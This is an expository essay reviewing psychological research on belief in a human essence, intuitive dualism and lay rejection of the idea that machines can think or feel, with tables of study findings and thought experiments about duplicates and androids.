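# Belief in human uniqueness and the rejection of machine descriptions of the mind

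## What it means to believe in a human essence and to describe a mind in machine terms

Belief in human uniqueness is the attitude that human beings differ in kind from everything else in the world, including animals and machines. For example, someone who holds this belief thinks people have something that chimpanzees wholly lack, not just that people are cleverer. The attitude has a long history in philosophy. *Feeling robots and human zombies*, a paper on why humanlike robots unsettle people, cites Aristotle and Descartes among the thinkers who stressed that the human mind is unlike anything else.

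Many people also reject descriptions of the mind in machine terms. They deny that thinking is a kind of computation, or that a machine could ever have a mind. Believing that humans are unique may lead people to this rejection, since someone who thinks humans have something no other thing can have will presumably not expect to find it in a computer. But the belief may not be the cause, even if the two attitudes usually occur together. People might find machine minds implausible first and conclude that humans must be special, or a religious upbringing might produce both attitudes. Some people may also have weighed the arguments for machine minds and found them weak. Philosophers have not settled the matter, so a psychological explanation of the rejection is not enough to show that it is an error.

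### Psychological essentialism

The guess draws on a theory about how people think about categories. The usual starting point for the theory is *Psychological essentialism* (Medin and Ortony, 1989), which proposes that people act as if the members of a category share a hidden nature, or essence, that makes them what they are. If someone shaved a tiger, dyed it sandy yellow and glued a mane around its neck, it would look roughly like a lion, but most people would still call it a tiger. They reason as though being a tiger depends on something that a change in appearance doesn't affect.

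Ahn, Kalish and colleagues define essential properties as those that determine whether a thing belongs to a category and also produce its visible features. On this view, a tiger's hidden nature makes it a tiger and gives it its stripes, so a tiger that loses its stripes is still a tiger.

People can believe in an essence without knowing what it is. Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, quote Medin and Ortony's remark that adults "act as if their concepts contain essence placeholders". A placeholder is a slot that a person assumes contains something, without knowing what. Rakoczy and Cacchione (2018), in *Essentialism*, point out that when asked what makes a tiger a tiger, most people defer to zoologists or expect future research to find out. The same can hold for the category "human". A person may feel certain that humans have something machines lack but be unable to name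 it, and on this theory that inability is no sign of insincerity. This makes the belief hard to measure, because even a firm believer may be unable to answer a direct question about the human essence.

Researchers therefore study it indirectly. Susan Gelman, in *Childhood Essentialism*, compares the method to inferring an unseen planet from its gravitational effects, and she collects the tasks that psychologists use with young children. In one, an experimenter describes a porcupine altered to look like a cactus and asks which of the two it is now. In another, the experimenter describes a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and never meets another rabbit, then asks whether it will prefer carrots or bananas and whether it will be good at hopping or climbing. By the age of four or five, children tend to answer that the porcupine is still a porcupine and that the rabbit will hop and prefer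 carrots. By seven or eight, they also hold that a raccoon cannot turn into a skunk, which is a harder case because the two animals are so alike.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that essentialism grew out of modern scientific ideas such as genes and chromosomes. Gelman replies in *Psychological essentialism in children* (2004) that preschool children reason in essentialist terms even though they know almost nothing about genes.

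However, the tasks do not all measure the same belief. Gelman reports that six- to eight-year-olds who learn that a trait is inborn do not infer that it cannot change, and that adults' questionnaire answers fall into at least two or three clusters. So a person might believe that a sharp boundary separates humans from everything else and still think human character is quite changeable, and a questionnaire on one of these beliefs would not measure the other.

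People think in terms of essences, but living things do not seem to have them. Species evolve, and biologists tell them apart by looking at breeding populations, not by finding a property that every member shares. Gelman therefore treats essentialism as something people bring to the world rather than something they discover in it. Even if essentialism is wrong about species, an essentialist's other conclusions may be true. For example, someone could be wrong to believe in a human essence and still be right that no computer thinks.

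Belief in a human essence is psychological essentialism applied to the category "human". People who think this way also credit tigers, elms and gold with essences, so the belief does not by itself place humans above other things. Human exceptionalism is the further view that what sets humans apart also makes them special or superior, and a person can hold one view without the other. Belief in a human essence rules out a thinking machine only if a person also supposes that thinking, or feeling, belongs to that essence and cannot occur without it.

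### Two senses of "human"

The psychologist Nick Haslam and his colleagues asked people whether various personality traits were unique to humans, and also whether the traits were part of human nature. They report in In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* that the two sets of answers did not match. People see uniquely human traits, such as politeness, as separating humans from other animals. They see human nature traits, such as curiosity, as central to being human, whether or not animals share them. A trait can belong to both categories, as imagination does, or to neither, as with timidity.

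In Haslam's usage, "human nature" traits such as warmth, emotion and openness distinguish people from robots, while "uniquely human" traits such as reason, civility and self-control distinguish them from animals. "Uniquely human" here means unique among animals and leaves open what a machine can do. Haslam, Bain and colleagues (2005), in *More human than you*, found that people treat only human nature traits as essences. On this evidence, ordinary people do not locate the human essence in the ability to reason, though philosophers have often named it as the distinguishing mark of humanity.

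The split also appears in how people treat one another. Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, proposed that denying people uniquely human traits likens them to animals, whereas denying them human nature traits likens them to objects or automata. Psychologists call the second mechanistic dehumanization.

A separate line of work studied minds instead of traits and reached a similar result. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports an online survey in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, an adult woman, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot. Each survey dealt with one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. Across 2,399 completed surveys, the 18 mental capacities fell into two groups whose members rose and fell together from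 character to character. The first group, experience, covers capacities to feel, such as hunger, and the second, agency, covers capacities to plan and act, such as self-control. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience. According to In-Mind, experience is the dimension that sets robots apart from humans.

Other psychologists doubt that there are exactly two dimensions. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (2022), Tzelios, Williams and colleagues had students rate 40 or more entities, from rocks and viruses to adult humans. In each of four studies, a single scale from no mind to a highly developed mind best described the ratings. The students rated only a handful of capacities, and a list that ranges from rocks to humans will mostly show how much mind people see in each thing, whatever other distinctions they make. Still, the 2007 survey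 had also found one dominant dimension, with experience accounting for 88 percent of the variation in its ratings and agency for 8 percent. In a research abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Probing How Americans Think About Mental Life* (2017), critics argue that agency and experience may describe how people tell dogs, robots and gods apart without describing how they divide up mental life itself. Telling such beings apart is all that comparing humans with machines requires, so this section uses the two terms only in that way.

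### Three claims about minds and machines

"Machine description" covers three claims that are easy to run together.

The computation claim is that thought is computation, a series of steps that a system carries out on its internal states according to rules, as a calculator does when it adds. The claim usually rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury brings on and that makes a creature wince and pull away, whether it occurs in nerve cells or silicon chips.

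The explanation claim is that science can fully explain the mind as a mechanism, by describing its parts and how they act on one another. Some mechanisms, such as the stomach, do not compute anything.

The machine-mind claim is that a machine could have a mind. Gray and colleagues summarise Alan Turing as holding that a computer has a mind if an observer cannot tell it apart from a human. The philosopher John Searle is the usual opponent of this claim, and *Feeling robots and human zombies* cites him for the view that artificial agents can never have genuine human mental capacities. People can also accept only part of the claim, granting a machine agency but denying it experience.

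Marta, an invented veterinary nurse, has spent twenty years watching animals lose and regain consciousness under anaesthetics. She has no doubt that the mind is something the brain does and that science will eventually explain all of it, so she accepts the explanation claim. But she thinks the brain does it by chemistry, much as the stomach digests. A computer program could model every enzyme in a stomach without digesting anything, and she sees no reason why a program that models a brain should think. She therefore rejects the computation claim, and because the machines she can imagine are all computers, she also rejects the machine-mind claim.

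Marta would count as a supporter of machine descriptions in a survey about whether science will one day explain love, but as an opponent in a survey about whether a robot could feel love. The opposite pattern is also possible, since someone can consistently believe in souls and think that God could give one to a robot. Most studies measure only one of the three claims, so a result about robots with feelings doesn't show what people believe about the limits of science, and two studies that seem to conflict may have measured different beliefs.

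### How to read the numbers

Much of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1, where one score falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where both rise together in a perfect straight line. Squaring r gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences in one score that goes along with differences in the other. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency and at 0.22 with its experience. The gap is much wider in shared variance, at about 67 percent for agency and 5 percent for experience.

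Those correlations compare 13 characters on scores averaged over many respondents, and averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. Correlations between two questionnaires that individuals fill in tend to be much lower. An r of 0.30 means that the two sets of answers share 9 percent of their variance. The rest comes from other things, including careless answers.

Researchers use a standardised regression weight when they are considering several possible causes at once. It is the expected change in an outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.) If a study predicted rejection of machine minds from belief in a human essence and from religiosity, it might find a weight of 0.30 for the essence belief. If two people were equally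 religious but one scored a standard deviation higher on that belief, that person's predicted rejection score would be 0.30 of a standard deviation higher. Unlike r, the weight generally can't be squared to get shared variance. It also depends on which other predictors are included, and it often shrinks when an overlapping one is added. Neither r nor the weight is enough by itself to establish which attitude came first.

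### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations for why people reject machine descriptions of the mind, and more than one may apply to the same person. The essence explanation is that people believe humans share a hidden nature that includes thinking or feeling, and conclude that a machine must lack that nature. The dualist explanation is that people believe the mind is distinct from the physical body, and therefore that no arrangement of physical parts could be a mind. The threat explanation is that people feel uncomfortable when the boundary between humans and machines blurs, and reject machine descriptions to keep it clear. The fourth explanation is that people have reasons for the rejection, possibly good ones, and their belief in human uniqueness contributes little to it.

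## The view that people reject machine descriptions because they believe in a human essence

Suppose a care home buys a robot that detects when a resident is crying, lowers its voice and stays by the bed until the crying stops. Many people would say the robot isn't really sympathetic, even if it behaved exactly like a good nurse. According to the essence explanation, this is because they think a nurse's sympathy comes from a hidden human nature that the robot lacks.

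### The argument from inheritance

People who reason this way assume that "human" is a natural kind, like "tiger" or "gold", meaning a category that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it. They also assume that a living thing gets its nature from its parents, so a tiger cub is a tiger because its mother was one. It seems to follow that engineers cannot give a human nature to something they build. They can design a robot that copies what sympathetic people do, but the robot will lack whatever causes people to act that way.

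The reasoning is sensible if its assumptions are true, and people successfully use similar reasoning every day. For example, nobody expects to find seeds in a wax apple, even if it looks just like a real one.

Psychologists have good evidence that people treat animal species as natural kinds. In one task that Gelman collects, an experimenter tells a child about Feppy, a character from far away. Feppy and all his friends think that a cat and a dog are the same kind of animal. By the age of four or five, children tend to answer that Feppy could not be right. They also tend to treat what is inside an animal as the cause of what it does. If an experimenter asks them to imagine a dog without its insides, they say that it is no longer a dog and can no longer bark.

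The evidence about inheritance is less direct. Children expect a rabbit that grows up among monkeys to hop and eat carrots, and one child said rabbits are that way "because that's how they are when they're born". But this task compares birth with upbringing, while the argument about robots depends on a comparison between birth and construction. A child who thinks monkeys cannot bring up a rabbit to be a monkey might still think a scientist could build a rabbit.

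Gelman also gives reasons to doubt that people always tie essences to birth. People essentialise gold, which is not born, and she allows that some may think a baby takes in an essence through its mother's milk or contact with the land. By the age of seven or eight, children tend to expect that someone who receives a mean person's heart in a transplant will become somewhat meaner. If people believe a surgeon can move part of one person's nature into another body, it is not obvious why they would think an engineer could never put it into a machine.

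The essence explanation has two versions. In the origin version, people think that only something with human parents can have a human nature. In the insides version, they think that human nature depends on having the right material inside, however it got there. Someone who held the origin version would deny that a cell-by-cell copy of a nurse had human sympathy, but someone who held the insides version would accept that the copy had it and deny it only to machines that run on motors and circuits. Reactions to ordinary robots cannot show which version people hold, because these robots have neither human parents nor human insides.

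### Which traits people treat as deep

The argument also depends on what people think the human essence contains. In the three 2005 studies by Haslam, Bain and colleagues, participants judged how common each trait is, how early in life it appears and how deep-seated it is. Haslam reports the following results in his later review.

| | Human nature traits | Uniquely human traits |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | curious, emotional, passionate, sociable, determined | analytical, artistic, idealistic, conservative, absentminded |
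| How widespread people think they are | common, and present in all cultures | less common, and variable between cultures |
| When people think they appear | early in development | late in development |
| Link with emotion | strong | none |
| Whether people treat them as an essence | yes | no |

In every study, the traits' average ratings as human nature were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their average ratings as uniquely human. An earlier study by Haslam and two colleagues found that people see human nature traits as biologically based, unchangeable and consistent across situations. Haslam likens the uniquely human traits to an Enlightenment idea of humanity, which stresses reason and cultivation, and the human nature traits to a Romantic one, which stresses passion and imagination.

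These ratings do not directly show that people credit humanity with an essence. Participants judged whether a trait such as warmth runs deep in the person who has it, not whether all humans share something that makes them human. In the same studies, undergraduates credited themselves with more of the human nature traits than they credited to the average student. Presumably none of them thought the average student was only partly a member of the species, so they must have been treating these traits as a matter of degree, whereas an essence is supposed to be all or nothing. A defender of the essence explanation could reply that every human has the capacity for warmth and only the amount varies, but the ratings do not test this.

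### Humans compared with animals, robots and gods

In *Subhuman, Inhuman, and Superhuman*, Haslam, Kashima and colleagues (2008) examined how people in Australia, China and Italy think humans differ from animals, robots and supernatural beings in mental capacities, rather than in traits. Participants thought that animals lacked higher thought and refined emotion but had sharper senses than humans, and that robots mainly lacked emotions and desires. They rated supernatural beings above humans in both thought and perception, so they did not regard powerful reasoning as uniquely human. The pattern was consistent across the three countries, although ideas of humanness vary between cultures in other ways.

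In *Animals and androids*, Loughnan and Haslam (2007) looked for the same pattern without asking for opinions. Participants had to respond quickly to words from two categories and ignore the rest, which is easier when a person already associates the two categories. They associated human nature traits with animals more than with automata, and uniquely human traits with automata more than with animals. They also associated artists with animals and businesspeople with automata.

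People think that analytical thought sets humans apart from animals, but also that it develops late and varies from person to person. They see emotion as deeper, but think that dogs have it too. This is a puzzle for anyone who expects the human essence to be what makes humans unique. People probably see language the same way as analytical thought, though Haslam notes that the evidence that they consider it uniquely human is informal.

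Haslam answers that an essence can either mark the boundary of a category or be the source of what its members are like. Wings, for example, are central to being a bird, but they don't reliably distinguish birds from other animals, since bats and insects have them too. Similarly, people might think of emotion as the source of much that humans do without thinking that only humans have it.

If people grant feelings to humans, dogs and chimpanzees but deny them to robots, they may believe in an essence shared by all living things rather than a specifically human one. They would still have an essentialist reason to reject the machine-mind claim, but belief in human uniqueness would have little to do with it. One test would be whether the people who separate humans most sharply from animals also resist machine minds the most. The two should go together if the resistance comes from belief in a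 human essence, but there is no reason to expect this if people think all living things share the essence.

On either reading, people should resist the idea of a feeling machine much more than the idea of a reasoning one. They might accept that a robot can plan a route or diagnose an illness, but not that it is lonely. They should also object to the computation claim more strongly when it covers grief than when it covers arithmetic. They have little reason to object to the explanation claim, since someone who thinks the human essence lies in the genes or the blood can expect scientists to explain it completely.

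Haslam cites Sherry Turkle, who reported in 1984 that many adults thought computers lacked "the essence of human nature", which they understood as emotion, intuition, spontaneity, and soul or spirit. Reasoning is missing from the list, as the essence explanation predicts. But the dualist explanation predicts that people would mention a soul, so Turkle's adults may have held both beliefs.

Judgements about robots also depend on which robot a person imagines. Phillips and de Visser (2026) point out in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* that researchers know little about what makes something seem machinelike. Experimenters have often just picked a few robots that looked mechanical to them. Someone who pictures a factory arm will probably deny it more feelings than someone who pictures a talking android.

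### Whether people essentialise the category "human"

People could treat emotional traits as deep without treating "human" as a natural kind. *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories* (Carmona, Guerra and colleagues, 2022) examined beliefs about the category itself among 224 adults from 36 countries. Each participant watched a two-minute video about what it means to identify with one large group, either "humans", "citizens of the world" or "daughters and sons". All three labels can cover everyone on Earth, so the researchers could compare different ideas of roughly the same set of people.

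Participants then rated their group on seven-point scales. They rated "humans" as more natural than "citizens of the world" (5.74 against 4.76), harder to change (5.65 against 4.77) and more clear-cut (5.23 against 4.41). They also agreed more strongly that humans are basically the same underneath (4.92 against 4.21). "Humans" scored slightly lower on stability over time, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

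However, "daughters and sons" scored about as high as "humans" on almost every item. This fits the origin version of the essence explanation, because a person becomes a daughter or son by having parents. But it also suggests that "humans" were not special in these ratings. "Citizens of the world" may simply be a weak category, and participants did see membership of it as more a matter of choice. The items also had low internal consistency (0.42 to 0.53, when researchers usually want at least 0.7), so Carmona and colleagues analysed each item separately. They did not ask participants about machines, so the study supports only the first step of the argument.

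### Real faces with an android label

Momen, Hugenberg and Wiese (2024), in *Social perception of robots is shaped by beliefs about their minds*, extended the experiment to machines. They relied on the fact that turning a picture upside down makes faces much harder to recognise, but has less effect on most other objects. If people process a face more like an object when they think it belongs to a robot, turning it upside down should impair recognition less.

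Every picture showed a real man, but participants read that the researchers were working with a designer whose robots were almost indistinguishable from humans. Participants studied 20 faces labelled "human" and, in a separate block, 20 labelled "android". The researchers assigned the labels at random. After each block, participants saw the 20 faces again among 20 new ones, all unlabelled and half of them upside down, and said which they recognised. The researchers scored them on d′ (d-prime), a measure that is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling old faces from new.

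Turning the faces upside down lowered the average score from 1.12 to 0.42 for faces labeled human, but only from 0.99 to 0.63 for faces labeled android. The drop was about twice as large when participants believed the face was human. In an earlier experiment, Momen and colleagues had found that turning pictures of robots upside down also reduced performance less than turning human faces upside down, but robots look different from people. In this experiment, the labels were randomly assigned to real faces, so differences in appearance can't explain the result.

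The result is fragile, though. The main analysis covers only 90 of the 233 participants. Momen and colleagues excluded 44 for poor recognition and 99 because they had not believed the story about the designer. With those 99 included, the effect of the label was no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the label affects only people who believe it, which is plausible. But participants reported their belief after the task, and those who had found the "android" faces odd may have been more willing to say that they had believed the story.

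The effect may also have nothing to do with a human essence. Momen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people processed the same face less as a whole when they thought it belonged to a student at a rival university. Presumably nobody thinks such students lack a human nature, so the android label may likewise have marked the faces as belonging to outsiders. The experiment does suggest that a belief about what something is can affect perception even when its appearance stays the same, and the essence explanation requires people to look past appearances in this way. However, the recognition task did not measure whether participants thought an android could think or feel.

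### Children and robots

If belief in essences leads people to reject machine minds, children should become more doubtful about robots as their essentialism develops. Preschoolers show some sign of this. *Between living and nonliving* reports that three-year-olds attributed more biological properties to humanoid robots than four-year-olds did, and five-year-olds attributed the fewest. *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* describes an earlier study with robotic cats and a robotic seal, in which older children were also less likely to attribute biological properties, such as needing food, to the robots.

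However, a child who denies that a robot needs food may still think that it has thoughts. Children also learn a great deal about animals and machines between three and five, which could explain the change without essentialism. Giving the same children both kinds of task would provide better evidence, by showing whether those who essentialise animals most are also the most doubtful about robots.

Other findings fit poorly with the essence explanation. Some of the robotic animals responded to what the child did, while others moved and made sounds regardless. Younger children were more likely to call the unresponsive robots alive, whereas older children were more likely to call the responsive ones alive. The older children seem to have taken responsive behaviour as a sign of life, although a strict essentialist would say a machine can copy such behaviour. A robot's appearance also matters. *A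 child-robot theater afterschool program* summarises research in which children and adults attributed more physical and emotional experiences to humanoid robots than to robots with mechanical faces.

An essentialist might answer with Gelman's observation that young children classifying an unfamiliar object on their own usually go by its appearance, especially its shape, but reason about its hidden nature when a trusted adult tells them what it is. People may therefore credit a humanlike robot with feelings because they have not settled what kind of thing it is. If so, telling them what it is should make its appearance matter less. The android label did this only in part, since turning a face upside down still made it harder to recognise.

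Sharp (2015) found that adults who scored high on a questionnaire about belief in a human essence tended to find an android creepier. But a person can find an android creepy without believing that it lacks a mind.

### Predictions that separate this view from its rivals

People may doubt that a robot has feelings because they think the mind is non-physical, because they feel threatened by robots, or because they have weighed the arguments. The doubt alone therefore does not favour the essence explanation, which has to make predictions that these other explanations do not.

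One test uses the cell-by-cell copy of the nurse. If the origin version is right, people should deny that the copy has human feelings, because a laboratory assembled it. Someone with a reasoned objection to computer minds could disagree. For example, Marta, the veterinary nurse who thinks that the mind depends on brain chemistry, would have to accept that the copy feels sympathy, because its brain has the same chemistry as the original's. The insides version also implies that the copy feels sympathy, so this test can support only the origin version.

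Belief in a human essence should also predict rejection of machine minds among people who are sure the mind is wholly physical. The dualist explanation gives no reason to expect this, since these people do not think humans have a non-physical mind that machines lack.

The essence and threat explanations predict different reactions as robots get better at behaving like people. If people are defending a boundary, a more convincing robot should provoke more resistance. If they believe in a human essence, better imitation should make little difference, because they think the robot lacks something that behaviour can't supply. Their doubts should also extend to machines that imitate other animals. Someone who believes strongly in essences should doubt that a robot tiger is ever really hungry, whereas someone who only wants to keep humans distinct from machines has no reason to care whether it is.

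## The view that people reject machine descriptions because they think the mind is not physical

According to the dualist explanation, people doubt that a care home's robot feels sympathy because they think the mind is not physical. Someone can doubt this without believing in a human essence.

Dualism gives people a reason to reject the explanation claim as well as the machine-mind claim. If the mind is not physical, no account of physical parts can fully explain it. Belief in a human essence gives people no reason to reject the explanation claim. It is less clear whether dualism gives them a reason to reject the computation claim, since a non-physical mind could still follow rules when it adds up a bill.

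Dualism does not by itself rule out a machine with a mind. Dualists believe that babies have minds, even though parents make them by physical means. They must therefore think that a mind can become joined to a new body, and they need a reason why it would join a baby's body but never a robot's. A religious dualist might answer that God gives souls only to humans. Another might say that only a human body is the right kind of thing to have a mind, which comes close to the essence explanation.

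### Why dualism might come naturally

Many people who have never read Descartes seem to reason as dualists. The psychologist Paul Bloom calls them "natural born dualists", a phrase Forstmann and Burgmer quote in *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*. In *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, the psychologist Iris Berent (2023) suggests how people might come to reason this way without being taught.

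Even newborns seem to expect a ball to start moving when another ball hits it, and react with surprise if it starts late. But people explain each other's actions by beliefs and desires. If a woman reaches for a bottle, an observer assumes her hand moved because she believed the bottle had water in it. Nothing touched the hand, so the movement seems to break the rule that objects move only when something touches them. Berent proposes that people resolve the conflict by treating the belief as something non-physical, which the rule doesn't cover.

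If Berent is right, people who are better at working out what others believe should be stronger dualists. She found a correlation of 0.24 between the two. That is in the predicted direction, but the two measures share only about 6 percent of their variance.

Berent and Platt (2021), in *Public misconceptions about dyslexia*, stress that intuitive dualism is a tacit habit, not the philosophical doctrine of dualism. A person may sincerely say that the mind is the brain and still reason as though it were not. In the Scientific American article *People Love the Brain for the Wrong Reasons*, Berent writes that thoughts seem "strangely ethereal" even to people who know that thoughts depend on the brain.

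### The replica task

Because the habit is tacit, researchers look for it in people's answers to imaginary cases. In the replica task, participants imagine that someone has copied a person's whole body and say which of the person's features the copy would have. If they think everything about a person belongs to the body, they should expect the copy to have every feature. Berent and Platt report that people expect the copy to have the same hair colour but not the same memory of a childhood friend.

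People might give this answer because questions about memories confuse them. So researchers have also asked about cases where the mind continues without its body, such as two people switching minds or a person surviving death. Berent and Platt report that the pattern then reverses, and people expect psychological features to persist more than bodily ones. Confusion would not explain this reversal.

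In a 2023 study, Berent gave 240 people a list of 80 psychological traits. Half were actions and emotions, such as walking and anger, and half concerned knowledge and beliefs, such as having the concept of a person. In her statistical model, the odds that a participant would expect a trait to appear in the copy were about two and a half times as high for actions and emotions as for knowledge and beliefs. The gap was clear among women but fell just short of statistical significance among men.

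The same participants also judged which traits would continue after death. On Berent and Platt's account, they should have judged knowledge and beliefs more likely to continue, but the difference between the two kinds of trait was not statistically significant. So this study found only half of the reversal that Berent and Platt describe.

Some answers to the replica task may also have little to do with dualism. A participant who thinks memories are tiny patterns in the brain might doubt that a machine could copy them. Another might take "body" to mean mainly limbs and organs.

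### Thoughts seem less physical than feelings

Berent's results are a problem for the dualist explanation. People treat knowledge and beliefs as the least physical part of the mind, and anger and vision as closer to the body. If they reject machine minds because machines are only physical, they should find a machine that knows things harder to accept than one that gets angry. But Haslam and his colleagues found that people in Australia, China and Italy readily grant robots the ability to reason while denying them emotions.

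A dualist could reply that people credit robots with knowledge only in a loose sense, as when they say that a satnav knows the way. The dualist could add that feelings might need both a mind and a living body, and that a robot would lack both. This is possible, but it makes the lack of a living body part of the reason for the rejection, which intuitive dualism alone does not predict.

Berent and Platt's account of how dualism combines with essentialism may fit better. They argue that people locate the inherited essence of a living thing in its body but think of knowledge as separate from the body, and so conclude that nobody is born with knowledge. In a further experiment with 242 people, Berent found that participants tended to say that actions and emotions are inborn and that knowledge and beliefs are not. On this account, people would treat emotions as part of the essence and thoughts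 as part of the non-physical mind. Someone who reasoned this way could deny that a robot has emotions because it lacks human insides, whatever she believed about souls.

### What people expect to survive death

Researchers often treat beliefs about death as further evidence of intuitive dualism. In *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues tested these beliefs with 10,195 people in 24 countries. Participants read about Bill, whose grandmother has just died, and answered yes or no to six questions about her. Five percent said she could still be hungry, and 11 percent said she still had a working brain. But 42 percent said she still knew Bill's favourite food, and 59 percent said she still loved him.

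On average, participants said that mental states continued in 47 percent of cases and bodily states in 16 percent. Psychologists usually take such a gap as a sign of implicit dualism. But in 19 of the 24 countries, the most common response was that all six states had stopped. A person can think that love is more likely than hunger to outlast the body and still think that both probably end with it.

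Barrett and colleagues (2021), whose work Hoogeveen and colleagues cite, had already made this objection. They studied six populations, including non-Western societies with a variety of beliefs. As in earlier studies, participants judged psychological traits more likely than bodily ones to continue after death. But in all six populations, most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people are capable of dualist thinking but assume by default that the mind stops when the body dies, which they call intuitive materialism.

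Their objection also weakens the evidence from the replica task, because a gap between two kinds of trait doesn't show that people think either kind is non-physical. *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children* (2021) reports that people in five cultures distinguish cognitive abilities from bodily sensations. Someone could make this distinction and still believe that both depend entirely on the brain.

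Still, some people who say they reject dualism show some sign of it. In the survey by Hoogeveen and colleagues, about a quarter of participants said they did not believe in life after death at all. Nearly a quarter of those people, or about 6 percent of the whole sample, said that at least one of the grandmother's states continued. Some of them may have meant only that Bill could still feel loved.

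### What people say about the mind and the brain

A more direct approach is to ask people whether the mind is physical. Because participants may not understand the question, Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025), in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*, asked the same questions about consciousness and digestion. Participants judged whether each process consists of physical material, whether that material is necessary and sufficient for it, and whether it interacts with the physical world. They generally described digestion as physical but were divided about consciousness. Misunderstanding alone is unlikely to explain this division, since participants evidently understood the questions when they were about digestion. People who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to describe consciousness as non-physical.

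The question about sufficiency matters most for machines. Someone who thinks a brain is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness will expect brain damage to impair consciousness and still deny that physical parts alone could produce it. Marta, the veterinary nurse, compares thought to digestion because she thinks the right chemistry is sufficient for both. Many people in this survey would reject her comparison.

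People who know that the brain affects the mind may still be dualists. Valtonen, Ahn and Cimpian (2021) argue in *Neurodualism* that when people hear that science attributes the mind to the brain, they adjust this claim to fit a belief that the two are distinct. In their view, people still think that the mind and brain interact as separate things, but suppose that the brain has the greater effect. In five earlier experiments, reported in *The Mind and the Brain Are Equal, but One Is More Equal*, Valtonen and Cimpian (2019) found that people expected an intervention on the brain to affect the mind more than an intervention on the mind would affect the brain.

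Someone who thinks thoughts are brain events should not expect this difference, because any change to the mind would then also change the brain. But the difference does not prove that people are dualists. Epiphenomenalists, who believe the brain produces conscious states that have no effect on it, would give the same answers without believing in a soul. The finding does show that a person can accept that antidepressants change moods without accepting the explanation claim. It may also help explain how people can learn neuroscience and still believe in a soul.

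### The Nature of Mind Scale

Most questionnaires place people on a line from dualism to physicalism. Forstmann and Burgmer developed the Nature of Mind Scale because many people do not fit on such a line. It measures agreement with eight positions on a scale from 1 to 7, using three statements for each position. The averages below combine four studies with 1,074 participants, mostly students and online volunteers in Britain.

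| Position | What it holds | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | mind and body affect each other | 5.00 |
| Non-reductive physicalism | the mind depends on the physical but cannot be reduced to it | 4.33 |
| Mystical monism | everything is part of one ultimate reality | 4.31 |
| Neutral monism | mind and body share an underlying neutral substance | 3.94 |
| Substance dualism | the mind is a separate, non-physical thing | 3.67 |
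| Reductive physicalism | the mind is nothing more than the brain | 3.45 |
| Panpsychism | every physical thing is conscious to some degree | 3.28 |
| Idealism | the physical world exists only in the mind | 2.56 |

Forstmann and Burgmer classify interactionism as a form of dualism, which would make a dualist position the most popular of the eight. But its statements say only that mind and body influence each other, and many physicalists would agree that worry can upset the stomach. In the first study, interactionism correlated more strongly with non-reductive physicalism (0.44) than with substance dualism (0.37). Substance dualism, the explicit view that the mind is a separate thing, and reductive physicalism both averaged slightly below the midpoint of 4, so neither average suggests that most people are firmly on one side.

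The first study also found a correlation of 0.44 between substance dualism and panpsychism, so people who think of the mind as separate from the body were more inclined than others to say that all physical things have some consciousness. This fits poorly with the dualist explanation, because someone who thinks a stone is slightly conscious has no obvious reason to deny that a computer is too. However, the researchers did not ask about computers, and people who hold this view may think that a computer has no more of a mind than a stone does.

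Forstmann and Burgmer list functionalism among the positions that earlier questionnaires included, but their own scale has no statements about it. This is a serious gap for research on machine descriptions, because the computation claim is usually based on functionalism. A functionalist who thinks a silicon system could have a mind would disagree that the mind is identical to the brain, and so would score low on that reductive physicalism item. Marta, who rejects machine minds, would agree with the item and score high. A researcher who used reductive physicalism to predict acceptance of machine minds would wrongly expect Marta to accept them and the functionalist to reject them.

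Other questionnaires mix dualism with belief in human uniqueness. The Free Will Inventory (Nadelhoffer et al., 2014) includes a statement that our having souls distinct from our bodies "is what makes humans unique". A dualist who believes that dogs also have souls should disagree with it. Someone who thinks that language makes humans unique should disagree too, unless she also attributes human uniqueness to souls. If people who agreed with this statement also rejected machine minds, researchers could not tell whether belief in souls or belief in human uniqueness was responsible.

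### An android and a physical duplicate

Asking people about two kinds of copy is a better way to separate the explanations. One is an exact physical duplicate, like the cell-by-cell copy of the nurse. The other is an android whose computer runs a perfect simulation of the original person's brain. Both would behave like the original, but only the duplicate would have a human body and brain.

The duplicate resembles what philosophers call a zombie, an imaginary being physically identical to a conscious human but with no inner experience. Frankish (2022) explains in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness* that the duplicate would share all of the original's physical properties. Anyone who thinks it would lack consciousness must therefore think that consciousness is something beyond those properties.

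| What a person believes | Would the duplicate have a human mind? | Would the android? |
|---|---|---|
| The mind is non-physical, and copying the body leaves it behind | no | no |
| A human nature comes only from human parents (origin version) | no | no |
| A human nature depends on human material (insides version) | yes | no |
| Thought depends on brain chemistry, as Marta believes | yes | no |
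| A mental state is defined by what it does (functionalism) | yes | yes |

People who accept the duplicate and reject the android are probably not relying on dualism. They may hold the insides version of the essence explanation or agree with Marta. People who reject both may be dualists or hold the origin version. Asking them what would happen if the original's soul moved into the duplicate could help to separate these two groups. A dualist could then accept that the duplicate had a mind, but someone who thinks a human nature requires human parents should still deny that it had a human mind.

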